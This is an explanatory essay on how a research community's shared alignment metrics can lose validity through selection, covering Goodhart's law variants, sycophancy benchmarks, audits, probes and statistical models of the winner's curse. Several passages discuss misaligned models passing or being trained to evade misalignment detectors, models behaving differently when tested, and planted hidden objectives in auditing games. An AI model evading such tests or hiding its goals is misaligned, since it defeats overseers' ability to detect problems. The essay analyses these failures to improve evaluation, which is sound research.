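# Field-level Goodhart effects in alignment research: what happens when a research community optimizes shared metrics

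## Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the measures used in alignment research

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. People first applied it to monetary policy and the evaluation of public services. It is also relevant to alignment research, which aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers and users intend, because researchers in this field use test scores to judge models, methods and often each other.

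*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language models and their evaluation, defines sycophancy as agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. Suppose that a fixed set of 500 questions, each including a user's mistaken opinion, becomes the standard sycophancy benchmark, and dozens of groups report their scores on it. Reviewers accept papers whose methods raise the score, other groups copy those methods, and the students who devised them find jobs. A method that makes models more candid in long conversations, which the benchmark does not cover, does very little for its inventors' careers. After some years, nearly every method in use is one that does well on the benchmark. An outsider may then be able to infer less from a high score about whether a model flatters its users, even though nobody cheated or trained a model on the questions.

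The target is the property researchers care about, which here is whether a system is aligned or whether a method makes it aligned. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the target, and an alignment metric is a proxy that researchers use to score models or methods on alignment. A field-level Goodhart effect occurs when a community weakens a metric's link to its target by using the metric to select papers, methods and careers. An in-model Goodhart effect occurs when developers weaken that link within a single system by training it to score well on the metric.

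### The original statements

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a regular pattern in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. His paper, republished as a book chapter (Goodhart, 1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, examined the troubles of British monetary policy after the authorities changed their approach in 1971. Central banks wanted to control inflation, and as an intermediate step they began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Of the several ways to measure money, each country chose the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart recounts this history in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person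 account on a central-banking blog. He calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

The banks had chosen the count with the best record until then. Anyone who picks the best of several noisy records should expect later results to look worse, even if no bank or borrower changes its behaviour. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships somewhat, but he does not separate the effect of selecting on past record from the effect of the policy. Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity. Goodhart also notes that authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, and so may overlook manipulation. A research group that has built a well-known benchmark is in a similar position.

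The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with how governments evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He described his evidence as predominantly anecdotal. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where private contractors earned money according to how much the undereducated children they taught gained on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific test items. Campbell thought that such tests may well be good indicators of achievement when teachers aim at general competence, but stop being so when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

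His police example concerns the second half of the law. Some jurisdictions judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This practice made the clearance rate less accurate and also changed the sentences that courts handed out.

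Campbell's law is the closest precursor of the field-level effect. Goodhart described a statistical relationship that fails under pressure, while Campbell described how an indicator on which jobs and money depend can damage the activity it is supposed to track. Applied to research, the second half of Campbell's law would predict that people drift towards questions the benchmark covers. His word "corruption" fits less well, since the groups in the sycophancy case did nothing dishonest.

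Most people now know Goodhart's law in a shorter form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording is from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the "audit explosion" in British universities. Strathern was passing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin from the year before. She gave the example of the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less examination results distinguish one student from another. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for open scholarship, applies her sentence to academia and predicts that people will likely abuse metrics of scientific evaluation.

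Strathern's wording is absolute, while Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell wrote "the more". Campbell's version is the most useful of the three for weighing evidence, because it allows for a metric losing only part of its value.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the popular slogan does not distinguish. In the paper's model, a "regulator" has a true goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, and keeps the options for which *M* exceeds a threshold *c*. A conference committee that accepts only papers above a certain score acts roughly this way. The paper also mentions evolutionary selection, in which each generation of options descends from the survivors of the last. This is closer to how methods spread when groups copy each other.

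The simplest model of **regressional Goodhart** is *M* = *G* + noise. Options with a high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and favourable noise, so *G* predictably falls short of *M*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Now suppose forty groups submit sycophancy methods of equal merit. The top method ranks first because it was lucky with the 500 questions, but the field copies it anyway.

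Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", the rule for revising an estimate in the light of evidence. These positions are compatible because, although the shortfall is always there, someone who knows how noisy the metric is can estimate it and discount the top score accordingly. Selection also still helps in this model, because the options above the threshold have a higher *G* on average than the options as a whole.

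**Extremal** Goodhart effects occur when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible causes: the relationship was only an approximation that worked in the range people had observed, or the world behaves differently beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In a research community, the makers of the sycophancy benchmark might have compared its scores with human judgement when models corrected the user in 40 to 70 percent of cases. If later methods reach 98 percent, partly by making models dispute whatever the user believes, true or false, the original comparison included no such models. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be abrupt.

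**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a metric and a goal are correlated but the metric doesn't influence the goal, so raising the metric leaves the goal unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from within a single trained model. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are long, and a system that selects for length then gets longer answers of the same quality. The paper cautions that in experiments this would look much like the regressional type. A research community can make the same mistake. Suppose that groups which report many safety tests also build better-aligned models, because both result from having a large safety staff. If a conference then requires ten tests in every submission, groups report more tests without enlarging their safety staffs, and reviewers can no longer learn anything from the number of tests.

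The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second party with its own goals. That party may know which metric the regulator will use and act on that knowledge in advance, or the regulator may create the problem by offering a reward. The usual example of such a reward is the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which is said to have led people to breed cobras. In alignment research, a developer that wants its model to look safe might run five sycophancy tests and publish only the most flattering result.

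Manheim and Garrabrant connect Campbell's law most closely with this adversarial type. That connection fits the Texarkana contractors but is too narrow for a research field, where the other three mechanisms can operate even when everyone sincerely wants aligned systems.

Assigning a real case to one of the four types requires evidence of the mechanism, not just a score that rose while the target did not. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the types as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and ask for such evidence. If the leading method was lucky with particular questions, it should lose part of its advantage on a fresh set of questions of the same kind. An extremal failure should appear at high scores but not at moderate ones. A causal failure calls for evidence that someone raised the metric by a route that bypasses the target, and an adversarial failure for some sign that a party with other goals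 acted on its knowledge of the metric. Few published cases include all of this evidence, and the mechanisms often occur together.

### What alignment researchers measure

Alignment concerns what a system would do across situations it has not yet faced, so researchers have to work from samples of its behaviour or signs in its internal workings. Every number they report is therefore a proxy. Researchers commonly used five kinds of proxy in 2025 and 2026.

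The most familiar measure is the behavioural benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task or ability, and that a research community typically chooses as a shared way to compare models. The test set is a collection of inputs, usually paired with the desired outputs, that developers keep separate from the training data. The metric turns the model's outputs into a score, usually a single number. A benchmark shows how a model responds to the inputs in the set. It does not show how the model responds in situations unlike those in the set, and the model may behave differently when it is not being tested.

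Safety benchmarks have multiplied quickly. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly 46 percent of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023 alone, with as many as 15 new datasets appearing in the first two months of 2024. Governments also rely on benchmarks, which the European Union's AI Act uses to help classify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Yet Ulurmak and Kurban found no single multidimensional safety protocol that developers applied consistently across the leading models. Organisations differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use. These differences make comparison difficult, but they also mean that the whole field does not yet focus on any one safety score. Pressure to optimize a score is more likely to build up within a narrower research area that has settled on a standard test.

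AI-run audits replace the fixed list of questions with a conversation. In Petri, an open-source tool, AI agents probe the model under test over many turns and score the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. An audit can therefore detect behaviour that appears only after several exchanges, which single questions would miss. It misses whatever the auditing agent does not try, and the AI judge's mistakes affect its scores. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that evaluation by language models can add uncertainty unless it is anchored to human judgement or to tasks with known answers.

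An auditing game tests investigators and their tools. One team deliberately trains a problem into a model, such as a hidden objective, and another team tries to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can tell whether the investigators succeeded. The game doesn't show whether problems that arise by accident in ordinary training resemble the planted ones or are equally easy to find.

Other researchers look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict a property such as whether a statement is deceptive. Its accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that this information affects the model's behavior. Interpretability scores measure how well a proposed description of a model's internal parts matches what those parts compute. A description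 can match well on the examples examined and still miss the mechanism that matters for safety. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want researchers to validate such internal indicators before treating them as safety metrics.

The last kind, performance gap recovered (PGR), comes from experiments on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. A weak model plays the part of the human supervisor and labels the training data for a stronger model, the student. Researchers then compare the student's accuracy with that of its weak teacher, and with that of the same strong model after training on correct labels:

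PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised strong model − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, the student 84 percent and the fully supervised model 90 percent, PGR is 24/30, or 0.8. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the method closed the whole gap. The calculation requires correct labels, both to train the fully supervised model and to mark the answers. Researchers can therefore compute PGR only on tasks where somebody already knows the answers, but the methods are meant for tasks where no human supervisor does.

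## How a research community can act as an optimizer

An optimizer, in the broad sense used here, is a process that tries options, scores them and keeps those that score well, whether or not anyone intends the outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes selection pressures as forces that shape which characteristics thrive in a system and which disappear over time. Its leading example for today's AI systems is gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to do better on a given objective. It adds that selection can also act on cultural practices, which include research methods.

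*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) applies Darwin's conditions for natural selection to laboratories. Research practices vary, some help scientists publish and find jobs, and students and colleagues adopt the practices of those who succeed. A field-level Goodhart effect similarly needs variation, a shared score, retention and repetition.

Variation means that groups try many different methods, which gives the community something to select from. The community also needs a shared score so that outsiders can rank the methods. For example, *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes that researchers who build auditing tools should judge them by how much they improve an AI auditor's results on a standard suite of test cases. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the selection of tasks strongly affects which machine-learning methods score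 best, so choosing a suite already favours some methods over others.

Retention happens when people use the ranking to decide which methods to publish, cite, adopt and fund, and which researchers to hire. Repetition means the next round starts from the retained methods. A method's luck on the 500 sycophancy questions won't help methods built on it when the questions are new. But those methods inherit a habit such as disputing every opinion a user states, and later rounds can strengthen it.

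A community with all four ingredients is an optimizer, but this alone does no harm. If the benchmark measured flattery perfectly, the same process would produce less flattering models. The Goodhart effect also requires that some methods raise the score without improving the target, and that the community keeps those methods because they raise the score.

### Papers, methods and careers

Peer reviewers select papers, usually over a few months. How much they care about scores seems to depend on the field. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about public rankings of language models. All three who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best-performing models. Researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure, and work in the privacy researchers'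 field is judged by formal guarantees instead. The sample of eight, recruited through one university and personal contacts, is too limited to show how common either custom is, and the study did not look at alignment researchers as a group. It suggests, however, that alignment researchers could face quite different pressures depending on where they submit their papers.

Other researchers and developers select methods. They can try a new one within days but may keep it for years. Seven of the eight people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed chose language models mainly on peers' recommendations. They also tested models themselves and tended to stay with one that was good enough. If researchers choose alignment methods in a similar way, a method that leads the benchmark but disappoints in use may be published yet gain few users. This check is limited, though, because colleagues may base their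 recommendations on a leaderboard.

Careers change most slowly because hiring committees and funders act on a record built up over years. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research organisation CNRS had about 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, a follow-up to their work, argues that methods can deteriorate even if no scientist changes behaviour strategically, as long as hiring and promotion are bottlenecks and success in passing them correlates with metrics that people can exploit.

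Smaldino and McElreath tested this logic in a simulation of 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each laboratory has a level of effort *e*, from 1 to 100, which stands for the rigour of its methods. More effort means fewer studies, because rigorous work takes longer, but also fewer false positives. For a laboratory that detects true effects with probability *W*, the false-positive rate is

α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

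One in ten new hypotheses is true, and journals accept new results only if they are positive. Occasionally an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds its replacement, which copies the founder's methods with small random changes.

Less rigorous laboratories have an advantage in the model because they publish more. With *W* at 0.8 and effort at its starting value of 75, the false-positive rate is 5 percent, and 36 percent of a laboratory's positive findings are false. If effort drops to 1, the false-positive rate rises to 67 percent and 88 percent of the positive findings are false, but the laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers. In the simulation, average effort fell over the generations. Replication slowed this decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the value of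 a new finding.

In this simulation, scientists compete on the number of publications rather than on benchmark scores. An alignment metric would affect publication through reviewers who favour high scores, which is more plausible in some fields than in others. Effort in the simulation would correspond to work such as testing a method outside the benchmark. A group that skips this work can submit sooner, and its students learn to skip it too.

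### Three tests for telling the effects apart

When a score no longer tracks its target, asking what would remove the distortion helps to identify the cause. A distortion that would disappear if nobody had trained a model on the metric is an in-model effect. One that would disappear if every researcher were honest comes from misconduct or selective reporting. A field-level effect would disappear if only one group used the metric, because it depends on comparison and copying between groups.

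| Case | Remains without training on the metric? | Remains if everyone is honest? | Disappears with only one group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer uses the metric as a training reward | No | Yes | No |
| A developer runs five tests and publishes only the best result | Yes | No | No |
| A laboratory reruns training until an audit passes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A group tunes its settings on a public benchmark | Yes | Yes | Partly |
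| A whole field adopts a method because of one lucky paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Training on a reward produces the clearest in-model effect. It pushes the model towards whatever earns the reward, and would do so even if there were only one developer. If the model then tops a ranking and other groups copy its training recipe because of that, a field-level effect adds to the in-model one.

The laboratory that reruns its training until a model passes the audit is harder to classify. No model has learned anything from the audit, and the laboratory may openly report how many runs it discarded, but the distortion can still be large. If every run produces a misaligned model and the audit wrongly passes one in ten of them, the chance that at least one passes within seven runs is 52 percent. This selection statistically resembles what happens in a field, but it takes place inside one organisation.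 It becomes a field-level effect when many laboratories do the same and the rest copy whichever recipe passed.

When a research group tunes a model on a public benchmark, some of the tuning is its own and some is inherited from other groups. According to RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, developers use benchmark numbers to choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of each training step), the mix of training data and which saved version of a model to release. A group working alone could overfit its settings to the benchmark this way. In practice, it also starts from settings that other groups chose using the same benchmark. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, describe how image recognition teams borrow design ideas and code from each other, so each published model passes some information about the test set to the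 next. If only one group used the benchmark, the inherited tuning would disappear, but the group's own tuning would remain.

The lucky paper passes all three tests. Suppose the winner among the forty equally good groups trained on unrelated data and reported its result honestly. If it had been the only group, its method might still have received a flattering score, but that would be an ordinary measurement error. Nobody would have picked that error out of forty for its size or dropped an equally good method to copy the group's.

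### Why selection can be weaker than training

A forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), argues that the damage done by pressure on a metric depends on how people apply it. Suppose that 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who discards every failure and keeps the first model to pass therefore has a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one.

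Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The post assumes that any misaligned model that fails the test needs only a tiny change in its parameters to pass. Training will probably find that change, so misaligned models will pass too and the chance of alignment will stay near 10 percent. The 50 percent figure follows mathematically from the set-up, but the 10 percent is the post's judgement about what training would probably do.

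One can also compare the two pressures in bits. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 150 methods takes log₂(150), or about 7.2 bits. If a community runs 150 finished methods on a benchmark once and adopts the winner, the benchmark can supply at most about 7.2 bits of selection.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give this count a formal basis. They measure how strongly the choice of a result depends on noise in the data, and prove that this dependence limits the average gap between the reported value and the true one. When all 150 methods are equally good, noise alone decides the winner and the dependence reaches the full 7.2 bits. It is smaller when one method is much better than the rest, because that method would win on most fresh test sets. A field that adopts a random method from the top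 ten also uses less information, log₂(150/10) or about 3.9 bits.

Training can draw on far more information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning on language models gives a single reward, often just success or failure, after an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit, so 100,000 attempts can supply up to 100,000 bits. Training on example texts gives denser feedback because the model gets it on every token. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the scale of the data used after a model's initial training at "a gigabit or megabit". Even a megabit is roughly 140,000 times as much as 7.2 bits.

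These figures are upper limits, and most of the information in a training set is unrelated to any one metric. Even a few bits of selection can cause a large distortion. If one method in 150 beats the sycophancy benchmark by making models contradict everybody, 7.2 bits are enough to find it. A single comparison of 150 methods will almost certainly miss a trick that only one method in a million contains, but training may assemble that trick gradually through many small rewards. The harm done by a round of selection therefore depends heavily on how common such tricks are among the methods researchers think of.

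### Researchers read the results and redesign

The figure of 7.2 bits assumes that all 150 methods existed before anyone saw a score. But researchers read the winning paper, look at the questions its method got wrong, and design their next method accordingly. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* accepts that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and can overfit as a result, but argues that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the metric.

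Redesigning methods in response to their scores increases the number of options one has to count. In Russo and Zou's example, an analyst looks at his data, drops some variables, picks a promising comparison and reports the strongest result. Their framework counts every analysis he could have ended up reporting, not just the ones he carried out. By the same reasoning, 150 published methods may be only part of a search through a much larger space. Suppose a field picks the best of 150 methods, develops 150 variants of it, picks the best of these, and continues for 20 rounds. The choices of winners alone can then carry up to 145 bits of information, not counting what researchers learned from the losing scores and from individual wrong answers.

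Arora and Zhang estimated how much information such a history could build up for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that tens of thousands of papers have used. They imagined an expert referee who knows everything anyone knew when the test set came into existence, but nothing learned since. They then asked how many bits it would take to describe a later model so that this referee could rebuild it. The description can simply name techniques the referee already knows, but it must fully explain any technique that became popular later, because that technique may owe its popularity to its scores on the test set.

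For ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, the answer was between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how the length of English text was measured and whether AlexNet, an influential earlier model, was treated as independent of the test set. These figures are upper limits, since much of a model's design is ordinary engineering that wasn't influenced by the test set. But they are about 60 to 140 times larger than 7.2 bits, so a count of finished methods may reveal little about the search that produced them.

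A small observation can also give a researcher disproportionate control over the score. *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* gives the example of a 50-bit password that guards a channel for a million-bit message. A sender who has the password controls all million bits of the output, while a sender without it has practically no influence. The sycophancy benchmark can be exploited in a similar way because the user's opinion is mistaken in every question. Anyone who notices this can build a model that always disagrees, and it will do well on all 500 questions. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* concludes that the gain from a single bit can be arbitrarily large, but only where the world is already set up to allow it. The same trick would not work on a benchmark in which the user is right half of the time.

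But alignment ideas come from "a community in dialogue with itself", and sometimes from the same few people, as *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the 2025 post, points out. If 150 methods are minor variations on three ideas, there are fewer distinct options to select from than the count suggests. If all three ideas are bad, however, every model that passes the test is misaligned. A developer who keeps trying should then expect to get the first false pass after about ten runs, if the test wrongly passes one misaligned model in ten. The calculation that gave a 50 percent chance of alignment holds only if some of the ideas work, so the reply advises developers to treat repeated failures as evidence against their ideas instead of just trying another one from the list.

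The argument that selection is the weaker pressure therefore holds for a single comparison of finished methods. It weakens with every round of redesign, but the bit counts don't show by how much, because they give only an upper limit on what researchers learned from a test.

### When a selected method also trains on similar data

Many alignment methods train a model, so both effects can occur at once. For example, a group might write thousands of practice conversations in which a user states a mistaken opinion and the model politely corrects it. The conversations include none of the 500 benchmark questions, but their format is similar. If the method scores well, other groups adopt it and write similar conversations. Training then improves each model's performance on something very close to the metric, while selection across the field favours the methods whose training data happen to look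 most like the test.

The question about training on the metric no longer has a clean answer here, because resemblance is a matter of degree. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* lists training on very similar proxies among the things that can weaken a test, and notes that ordinary internet text may already contain demonstrations of it. It also shows that a weaker test does not always mean a worse outcome. By Bayes' rule,

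odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

In the earlier example, 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned models passed, a ratio of 9. The prior odds that a model was aligned were 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass were even. If the practice conversations raise the pass rate of misaligned models to 45 percent, the ratio falls to 2. If the method does nothing else, only 18 percent of the models that pass are aligned. But if the conversations also have some of their intended effect, so that half of all models come out aligned, then 67 percent of those that pass are aligned. This is better than the original 50 percent, even though the test has become much less informative. The method breaks even if one model in three comes out aligned.

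Researchers cannot tell these outcomes apart from a benchmark score, because the pass rate rises in both, so the two kinds of method look equally worth copying. The same ambiguity affects sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler parts, because their training objective overlaps with the scores researchers use to compare them. It also arises when AI agents do the research. Anthropic (2026) had agents repeatedly revise alignment training methods to raise scores on safety benchmarks, and also checked the best method with a Petri audit.

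Researchers can partly separate the two effects by experiment. They can rerun the popular method with practice conversations that look nothing like the benchmark. If its advantage disappears, the advantage came from the resemblance. They can also compare the popular method with those the field passed over, using long conversations or another test that nobody used to choose between them. If the rejected methods do just as well, the field preferred the popular one more because of its benchmark scores than because of any difference in how the models treat their users.

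## How selection distorts results when nobody games the measure

If forty equally good groups compete on the sycophancy benchmark, luck alone decides the winner. Real methods also differ in how much they improve a model and in how well they happen to suit the benchmark, so a winning score usually contains some of each. One can write a method's score *U* as a sum of three parts:

*U* = *V* + *M* + *e*

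*V* is the true alignment gain, the method's effect on the target. *M* is the metric-specific part, which recurs on fresh questions of the same kind but is not part of the target. (Manheim and Garrabrant used the same letter for the whole metric.) The points a model earns by disputing every opinion belong to *M*. Sampling noise, *e*, comes from the particular questions, the random seed or the judge, and does not carry over to a fresh draw. A group can get a high *M* without gaming anything, for example if its practice conversations happen to resemble the benchmark more than other groups' do.

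### How much of the best score is real

Suppose that the three parts vary independently across methods and follow normal distributions, and measure each from its average. How much true gain should one expect from a method that scores *u*? The covariance of *V* with *U* is simply var(*V*), because *V* is independent of the other two parts. Now subtract from *V* the multiple *bU* of the score, with *b* = var(*V*)/var(*U*). The remainder has zero covariance with the score. For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. This gives

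E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*M*) + var(*e*))

In other words, one should multiply the score by the target's share of the total variance.

As an invented example, suppose 100 methods have scores made up of three independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is about the sampling noise on a 500-question benchmark where models get 70 to 75 percent right, although some of this noise affects all methods alike and so doesn't change their ranking. The values for the other two parts are arbitrary. The scores then have a variance of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 8.7 points above it, of which only a third, 2.9 points, is real.

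On fresh questions, the winner's expected score falls to 5.8, because 2.9 points of luck disappear. Half of the remaining score still comes from the metric-specific part rather than alignment. The fresh test can't separate the two, because the metric-specific part recurs on every set of questions of the same kind.

Selection did help here. A method picked at random has an expected true gain of zero, while the method with the highest score has an expected true gain of 2.9 points. Of the 100 methods, the one with the largest true gain has about 5.0. Even if a bigger benchmark removed all sampling noise before selection, the winner's expected true gain would rise only to 3.5.

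The number of competitors matters too:

| Methods compared | Expected best score | Expected score on fresh questions | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 3.7 |

The winner of a larger contest is better, but its score also overstates its merit by more points. This is a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated what is for sale. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's numbers after finding an error in their simulation, but this pattern remained. In the extreme case of the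 forty equally good groups, luck alone gives the winner an expected lead of 4.3 points over the average when sampling noise is 2 points.

The forum post *How much do you believe your results?* works through the same problem for the director of a research programme who picks the best of 2,000 health interventions from noisy trials. In that example, the director should halve the measured performance. Measured performance on the alignment benchmark should be cut by two-thirds because the benchmark has a source of error that a well-run medical trial lacks.

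Discounts should also grow as a field matures, because real improvements tend to get smaller and harder to separate from noise. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) call this "signal shrinkage" in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*. If the standard deviation of *V* in the example drops from 2 points to 1, the expected best score falls only from 8.7 to 7.5, but the real part falls from 2.9 to 0.8, a decline that is hard to see from the top of the leaderboard alone.

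You and colleagues express the link between scores and true value as a correlation:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² *r*)

Here *r* is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value, and *q* is the probability that reviewers verify a claim instead of relying on a proxy. In the example *r* is 2, so ρ is 0.58 without any verification and 0.82 if reviewers verify half of the claims. But the formula reduces the error in every submission, while the paper describes reviewers checking some submissions fully and others not at all. In that case the formula should use (1 − *q*) instead of (1 − *q*)². Verifying half of the claims would then raise ρ to only 0.71, so occasional checks help less than the published formula implies.

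Over several rounds, luck becomes less important than *M*. Suppose the field develops 100 variants of the winner, picks the best on fresh questions, and repeats this until it has run five contests in all. Each winner's successors inherit its true gain and its metric-specific gain, but not its luck. The final winner's expected score is about 32 points: 14.5 from true gain, 14.5 from metric-specific gain and 2.9 from luck. Using fresh questions each time keeps the luck small, but less than half of the final score is a true gain in alignment.

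### When harder selection stops helping

These results depend on normal distributions, in which extreme values are so rare that a very high score usually means all three parts are fairly high. If the errors have a heavy tail, large errors become rarer so slowly with size that a very high score most likely comes from a single extreme error.

In the sycophancy example, suppose that one method in a hundred, whatever its true merit, turns models into contrarians and so earns 30 extra points. With ten methods, there is a 90 percent chance that none has this effect, and the winner's expected true gain falls only slightly, from 1.8 points to 1.6. With 100 methods, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does, and such a method will almost certainly win. The expected true gain falls to 1.3 points, so a search ten times larger produces a worse result on average. With 1,000 methods, about ten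 have this effect, and selecting the best of those ten brings the expected true gain back up to 1.7 points, compared with 3.7 if no method had the effect.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for several distributions. In one case, true quality lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, meaning that the chance of exceeding some value falls as a fixed power of that value. Harder selection then raises the expected quality of what passes at first, but quality later drops sharply and ends up no higher than without any selection. As a rough guide, the paper puts the danger point where the selected fraction equals √(1/ρ² − 1), with ρ again the correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14 percent could be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent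 would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Few alignment metrics could meet that standard, but the guide applies to thick-tailed errors and a bounded goal. When true quality also follows a power law, selection can be much stricter before it does harm. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm appeared only when selection kept about one option in four million, far beyond what a field comparing 100 methods could reach. If true quality has a thicker tail than the errors, the measure becomes more reliable at the top. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* argued similarly that if the best intervention is ten standard deviations above the mean, normal noise hardly affects the estimate of its quality. So if a few alignment methods are far better than the rest, a noisy benchmark may be good enough to find them.

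*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalizes both outcomes for a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value of options above a threshold returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" refers to this outcome, in which selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. As long as errors are independent, selection can't do worse than a random choice, because a method with a higher *V* always has a better chance of passing.

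Selection does outright harm only if the error depends on the true gain, but this doesn't require heavy tails. Suppose that the methods that push models hardest to contradict users earn the most metric-specific points and also tend to do the most damage to honest conversation. Let *M* have a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of −0.75 with *V*, and keep the rest of the original example. The variance of the scores is 4 + 16 + 4 − 12, which is again 12. The expected best score is still 8.7 points, falling to 5.8 on fresh questions. But the winner's expected true gain is now −1.4 points, so the average method would have been a better choice. Nobody could tell this field from the original one by benchmark scores alone, even with an unlimited supply of fresh questions of the same kind.

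Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the general formula for normal variables. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the error and *c* their covariance, the expected goal when the measure exceeds a high threshold *m* is approximately *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). They assume the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive result. The harmful example breaks that assumption because its error variance is 20 and its goal variance is 4. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the goal falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The shape of the tail is therefore not enough to predict the damage.

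A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how bad the result can be when a flawed measure is used to choose among ready-made options. They drew 100,000 recommendation algorithms at random and scored them with a measure that underestimated how far a user's stated preferences drift towards content already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while the best available one achieved 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about practice, since they built the flaw into the measure themselves.

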